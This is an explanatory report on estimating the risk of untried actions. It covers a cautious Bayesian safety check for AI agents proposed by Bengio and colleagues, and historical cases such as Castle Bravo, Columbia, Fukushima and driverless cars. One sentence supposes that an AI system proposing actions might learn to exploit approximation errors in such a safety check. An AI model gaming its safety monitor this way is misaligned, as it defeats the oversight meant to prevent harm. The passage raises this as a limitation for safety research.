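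Adding up the risk limits for separate parts can also make a system look riskier than it is. Suppose an accident happens if either of two parts fails, and each has passed 3,000 trials. The rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each part, which adds up to 2 in 1,000. But the limit for the whole system should also be 1 in 1,000, because if the two failure rates added up to more than that, the chance of both parts passing every trial would be below 5%. With ten such parts, the sum would be ten times too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for this compounding, which can distort comparisons between a risk estimated from many parts and one estimated from a single test.

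Engineers can also test a model on past accidents that they left out when fitting it. If fast openings have burst similar pipes at five other plants, they can fit the simulator without those records and then give it the conditions before each accident. Predicting all five ruptures would be some evidence that the simulator works, but a simulator that misses 45% of accidents would also predict all five about 5% of the time. The test also has to include openings that ended safely, because otherwise a simulator that always predicts a rupture would get a perfect score. The excluded accidents may still influence the model, since engineers who read about the five ruptures at the time may have chosen equations that allow for them.

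### Judging an action by the worst plausible theory

People still have to decide which actions to allow when outcomes remain scarce. The overall risk of 0.52% is an average in which model B has a weight of only one tenth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a more cautious rule for AI systems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare it to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which member is right, but the true risk can't be higher than the highest risk any member predicts, so an action is acceptable if that highest risk is acceptable.

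A committee that included every imaginable theory would reject every action, so the rule consults only those that remain plausible. One ranks the theories by their probability given the data D. For each theory, one adds up its own probability and those of all the theories ranked above it, and keeps it if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of that total. The estimated harm of an action is then the highest figure that any remaining theory gives:

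$$\text{risk bound}=\max_{\tau\ \text{kept}}P(\text{harm}\mid \text{action},\tau,D)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds at every moment if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's starting probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's probability has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever falling below $\delta$ times its starting value. As long as it stays above that level, the rule keeps the true theory.

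Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence, so $\delta$ is 0.05. Model B started at 10%, so $\alpha$ must be below 0.005, and she chooses 0.004. She allows an action only if its risk is below 1%. The table compares four ways to judge a fast opening.

| How she judges the risk | Estimated risk | Decision at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 0.02% | Allow |
| Average of A and B | 0.52% | Allow |
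| Cautious rule, α = 0.004 | 5% | Refuse |
| Cautious rule, α = 0.2 | 0.02% | Allow |

When $\alpha$ is 0.2, the rule discards B because its 10% is too small a share of the total. The bound then equals A's figure, and the guarantee no longer covers the case where B is true.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler version, which takes the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. For the valve, this is again model B. The simpler version's guarantee holds only after enough data have accumulated. It also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories give the same probabilities to everything in the data. The last assumption tends to fail for untried actions. Models A and B make the same predictions about slow openings, so observing more slow openings would never show which model is right. The version that keeps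 a set of theories doesn't need this assumption, because it keeps both models.

Both versions assume that the true theory was on the list from the start with a probability above zero. If a fast opening makes the valve's packing leak and no theory includes the packing, the guarantee does not apply, and the operator faces the problem of the flawed calculation again. Adding a very large number of theories helps only in part. If the true one started at one in a million, $\alpha$ has to be below 1 in 20 million, and for almost any action, a set that large is likely to include some theory that predicts harm from it. Present methods also cannot compute the probabilities of so many theories exactly, and any approximation introduces errors. An AI system that proposes actions might learn to find those that exploit the errors.

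To test how the caution affects reward, Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds of a simple game in which an agent chose among ten actions, up to 25 times per round, and learned about their rewards as it went. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game "exploded" and the round ended, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. With a small $\alpha$, the rule blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely exploded but collected little reward. Explosions were common when $\alpha$ was close to 1, because the rule blocked few actions. At intermediate values, the rule performed much like simply averaging the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

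Explosions were common even when the researchers gave the safety check the true theory, if it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. Over 25 such actions, the chance of at least one explosion can reach

$$1-0.9^{25}\approx93\%$$

A limit on each action therefore has to be far lower than the risk one would accept over a whole day or year.

Refusals also prevent the agent from learning that it was too cautious. At the plant, 65 uneventful fast openings would lower B's probability enough for the rule to discard it, but the rule blocks every fast opening until B is discarded. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a theory that wrongly predicts harm from a harmless action may never be ruled out, however much data the agent collects, and they suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent. The operator could instead run the half-speed test. A reading of 12 bar would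 cut B's probability to about 0.1%, and the rule would then allow fast openings, which carry an estimated risk of 0.02% under A.

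## Hazard predictions compared with what happened

People calculated the danger of some hazards beforehand, so we can compare their predictions with what happened. The records often show what data the model used, how far the new case fell outside that data, and whether the model included the cause that mattered.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, Edward Teller warned other physicists in the American atomic bomb project that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe estimated that this was very unlikely. But physicists couldn't exclude the possibility by experiment before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke,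 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

The best-known analysis is a secret Los Alamos report from 1946, a year after Trinity, so it was a prediction about larger bombs still to come. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, while its electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. At each temperature T, the safety factor is

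$$S(T)=\frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy production}}$$

The reaction can spread only if S falls below 1. Because they didn't know the fusion rate, the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic version, any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would fuse, and every fusion would release the largest plausible amount of energy. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. S was lowest, at about 1.6, just above a temperature of 10 million electronvolts (MeV), or roughly 100 billion degrees.

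A bomb would also have to heat enough air. The particles that fusion produces travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a much smaller ball of hot air. A ball with that radius contains about $4\times10^{31}$ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each has an average energy of 15 MeV, which makes $6\times10^{32}$ MeV in total. Complete fission of a kilogram of bomb material releases about $4\times10^{26}$ MeV, so heating the ball would take at least

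$$\frac{6\times10^{32}}{4\times10^{26}}=1.5\text{ million kilograms}$$

The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory later used an accelerator built in the early 1950s to measure the fusion rates. According to Wiescher and Langanke, fusion was less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. Their error was therefore in the safe direction, and their conclusion held. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and the air didn't ignite.

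The fact that the atmosphere has not ignited is weak evidence by itself. There have been roughly 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, so the rule of three would only limit the chance of ignition to about 0.6% per explosion. Even that limit overstates the evidence, because nobody would have survived to record an ignition. The Oak Ridge measurements are better evidence, since they could have shown a higher fusion rate and the physicists would have survived to record it.

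Konopinski and his co-authors admitted that burning might spread in some way they hadn't considered, and called further work "highly desirable". Their analysis was cautious, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that it omitted a reaction in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction had no bearing on ignition, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled carbon-14's share of the carbon in the atmosphere worldwide.

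### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the bomb used a new kind of fuel, and scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons but got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons. The actual yield was therefore two to three times the prediction.

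Ord and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, which is that the designers neglected lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and produce tritium, which then fuses and adds to the explosion. Bates and Chadwick (2024) argue in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false.

They agree that physicists knew little about the reaction. Its cross section, a measure of how readily it occurs, is about 300 millibarns for the fast neutrons that matter here. In a paper published on the day of the test, a Los Alamos physicist estimated 50 millibarns for one part of the reaction. By July, another had estimated 325 for the whole reaction. Yet when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern programs, the lithium-7 reactions didn't contribute very significantly to the yield. A colleague at Livermore,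 the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect another error, perhaps in how the 1954 calculations treated materials under extreme pressure, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

Their article gives the conclusion without the calculation, so outsiders can't easily check it. The conclusion also comes from a simulation of an explosion that nobody is going to repeat. Still, two laboratories reached it with far better data on lithium than the designers had, and the older explanation seems to have rested mainly on the reaction being missing from the designers' model. Almost any model leaves something out, so it is easy to blame an omission for a bad prediction. To find out whether the omission mattered, someone has to correct it and rerun the calculation.

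The designers' best estimate of Castle Bravo's yield was badly wrong, but the true yield fell at the edge of the range they had given. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, cite a message sent eleven days before the test, in which the designers gave about 15 megatons as the highest yield that safety planners should allow for. The test's organisers used the highest possible yields to plan the protection of people and the most probable yields to plan the protection of equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had aircraft keep a distance based on an even higher limit, which Kunkle and Ristvet think may have prevented immediate deaths.

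Fallout planning went worse. Radioactive debris reached three inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the expected yield, because the size of a mushroom cloud doesn't depend strongly on yield. They cite Castle Union, a later 7-megaton test in the series, whose cloud was 45 miles wide within ten minutes, not much different from Bravo's. Bravo also exploded over a coral reef, so its cloud contained more of the large particles that fall quickly to the ground.

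The planners had expected harmful fallout within a wedge that started 15 miles wide and stretched 500 miles downwind. They had little relevant experience. Scientists had scaled up fallout measurements from a 1951 surface explosion in Nevada. That explosion yielded 1.2 kilotons, so even Bravo's expected yield was about 5,000 times larger.

Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency that published their history, so they may have wanted to defend the people who ran the test. But the Union cloud is good evidence for their main point, and it means a correct prediction of the yield would not have protected the islanders.

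### Columbia's last flight

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that predicted how deeply debris would dig into the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. Its developers had fitted it to tests with small projectiles. One of the engineers' slides gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests, a ratio of 640.

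Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the metal underneath, though people often describe it as a model that wrongly predicted safety. The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth of holes in tests with small projectiles, and because it did not account for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

Both reasons were sensible for small debris, but the first relied on the same tests, and the foam was far outside their range. Nobody knew whether Crater would still overestimate the damage from something 640 times larger, so the engineers had no test results to justify replacing its alarming answer with a reassuring one.

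The foam had in fact hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. Crater didn't cover these panels. The engineers assessed them with a separate tool based on ice tests, and reasoned that foam would do less damage than ice because it is lighter. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. The shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died.

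In July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at one of these panels at 237 metres a second. It made a hole about 40 cm across, as Warwick reported. An earlier shot had only cracked a panel, and the size of the hole surprised the testers. The official findings, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, include that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for evaluating such damage, and that the panels resisted impacts much better than their specifications required.

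Unlike in most predictions of this kind, the damage already existed, so the engineers could have looked for it. NASA engineers or managers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, according to the investigators' account on Spaceflight Now. The investigators counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. A clear picture of the hole would have been much better evidence than any calculation from debris 640 times smaller.

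Past flights had also made debris seem less dangerous. On the shuttle's first flight in 1981, debris damaged tiles so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Before *Columbia*'s last flight, shuttles had returned safely 111 times, often with some damage. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a 2.7% chance of losing a shuttle during each re-entry, even if every flight had been alike.

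### Meltdowns and the operating record

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, by a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first large attempt to calculate how often nuclear reactors would melt down. Nobody had a useful record of meltdowns at commercial plants, so the team worked from more common failures. They listed the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and then the safety systems that would have to fail afterwards. If $\lambda_i$ is the yearly frequency of starting event i and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that safeguard j fails once that event and the earlier failures have occurred, the meltdown frequency is

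$$f=\sum_i \lambda_i\prod_j p_{ij}$$

The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for the two American plants it covered. In 1978 a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

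By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with three accidents that destroyed a large part of a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At the study's rate one would expect a single accident. The chance of three or more would be

$$1-e^{-1}\left(1+1+\tfrac12\right)\approx 8\%$$

This is some evidence that the rate was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but the strength of the evidence depends on what is counted and when. Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from the plants in the study. If it is excluded, the chance of at least two accidents at that rate is about 26%. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and if each counts separately, the chance of at least five meltdowns is about 0.4%. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because one tsunami caused all three. For a count made immediately after Fukushima,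 at about 14,500 reactor-years, the chance of at least three accidents is about 4%, but the accident itself prompted many people to count then.

The causes of accidents are easier to compare with the calculation than their rates are. The accident at Three Mile Island was a new combination of fairly ordinary failures. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had included failures like the stuck valve and had found small leaks to be important, but its methods dealt poorly with harmful actions that people took because they misunderstood the situation.

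At Fukushima, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the backup generators the plant needed for cooling. The plant's owner had prepared for waves of 5.7 metres. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a large offshore earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres, but managers regarded the assumed earthquake as hypothetical and asked for more study. The flood also disabled several safeguards at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have made the accident seem almost impossible.

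### Storms that a weather model had never seen

Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested a learned simulator's predictions of rare hazards more systematically in 2025. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that learns from past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours. It makes longer forecasts by building on its own predictions. The researchers trained several versions on data from 1979 to 2015, including one with all the data and another with every tropical cyclone in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, removed. They then gave each version the conditions before real category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

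All versions of the model predicted ordinary global weather about equally well, but the version trained without strong storms couldn't accurately forecast category 5 storms. It usually predicted a storm, but one much weaker than the storm that occurred. A forecaster could not have anticipated this from the model's average score alone.

The researchers also trained versions with strong storms removed from the data for only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some success in forecasting category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. The version trained without any strong storms had to forecast storms stronger than any in its training data, and this difference mattered more than the amount of data.

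This experiment has an advantage over most cases in this section, because the researchers chose what to remove and could compare versions that differed only in that respect. However, it tested only one model design, although the researchers expect similar designs to behave alike.

Later in 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several other learned models with the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast on events that broke the records in the training data. The physics-based forecast had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges, although learned models often do better on ordinary weather. The learned models tended to predict temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and the errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. The physics-based model's equations also apply to temperatures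 never recorded in a particular place, which probably explains part of its advantage. Newer learned models may do better, but they would need the same test.

### Simulated and recorded car crashes

In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that occurred around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They simulated what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving one of the vehicles. When the software replaced the driver who started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe.

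Four years later, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published real crash rates for 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and its 95% interval runs from 39% to 99%.

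The real results agree in direction with the simulations, but both come from the same company, and their percentages measure different things. A reconstruction shows how many old crashes the software would have avoided, but not how many new ones it would cause on trips that human drivers completed safely. The road data include both, but they don't yet cover enough miles to test the claim about fatal crashes. At the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles.

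A set of old crashes can leave out some hazards, as an accident in San Francisco in October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. A human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car, so few records of human crashes would have given engineers a reason to test for this. A simulation that ended at the first impact would also have missed the dragging.

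Companies also use simulations to judge individual accidents. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, at under 6 miles an hour. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. Nobody can check this against what happened, because no human was driving. The comparison also depends on how fast the simulated driver was going before the child appeared, since a careful person might have slowed down near a school.

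### How the cases compare

The table uses the four degrees of being untried introduced at the start of this report: a new situation, a new combination, a new magnitude and a new cause.

| Case | What was new | Whether the model included the decisive cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the air | Magnitude | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Bravo's yield | Fuel, and so possibly a new cause | Unknown |
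| Bravo's fallout | Magnitude | Yes, but on too small a scale |
| *Columbia* | Magnitude, and a different part of the wing | No |
| Three Mile Island | Combination | Partly: the valve, but not the operators' mistake |
| Fukushima | Magnitude | Yes in the owner's 2008 calculation, but not in the plant's design |
| Category 5 storms | Magnitude | No, when training left out all strong storms |
| Driverless cars | A new driver in familiar traffic | Yes for the old crashes, but not for new kinds |

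Distance from past data doesn't by itself explain which predictions failed. The ignition report covered bombs thousands of times larger than any yet tested, and its conclusion was right. The report considered only whether one rate could exceed another, and used the worst defensible value for each unknown. The designers of Bravo needed a single best estimate, in which an error in either direction would show. An operator who can't predict the pressure that opening a valve quickly will cause might still prove that it will stay below the pipe's limit, if she knows enough physics to find a worst-case value.

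In three of the cases, someone had calculated something close to the bad outcome or worse. Bravo's designers had mentioned 15 megatons, Crater had predicted a hole through the tiles, and Fukushima's owner had a tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres. Ogle allowed for more than 15 megatons when he decided how far aircraft should stay from Bravo. At NASA and Fukushima, people set the warnings aside because the calculations rested on doubtful assumptions. Those doubts were reasonable, but they weren't evidence of safety. It would have been better to look at the wing, and to protect the generators while the study went on.

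### What one outcome can show

Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, people at NASA gave very different estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported that they ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The shuttle had completed 24 flights without a loss. Those flights favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only

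$$\frac{0.99999^{24}}{0.99^{24}}\approx 1.27$$

The loss on the next flight favoured the engineers' figure by

$$\frac{0.01}{0.00001}=1000$$

One disaster can therefore discredit a confident prediction of safety. It doesn't strictly refute the prediction, since an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can still happen, but it should have changed the mind of anyone who had thought a figure like 1 in 100 even slightly plausible. One uneventful flight gives the prediction very little support, because it is almost as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 100,000.

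A single disaster is also weak evidence of the true rate. After *Challenger*, the shuttle had one loss in 25 flights, and a standard 95% interval for the chance of a loss ran from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. The engineers' figure looks good today because of the shuttle's full record of two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Famous failures can't show how often hazard predictions fail, either. Suppose engineers make 1,000 predictions and 10 are badly wrong. If historians write about all 10 failures and 10 of the successes, half of their cases will be failures, although the real share is 1%. Most successes leave nothing to write about, because a bridge that stands as calculated doesn't lead to an inquiry. The ignition report is an exception, famous because of what would have happened if it had been wrong.

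To estimate a failure rate, someone has to decide which predictions to count before knowing how they turn out. Weather services come close to doing this, since they keep every forecast and compare it with the weather that follows. Driverless car companies could do something similar by publishing their simulated crash rates for a new city before driving there.
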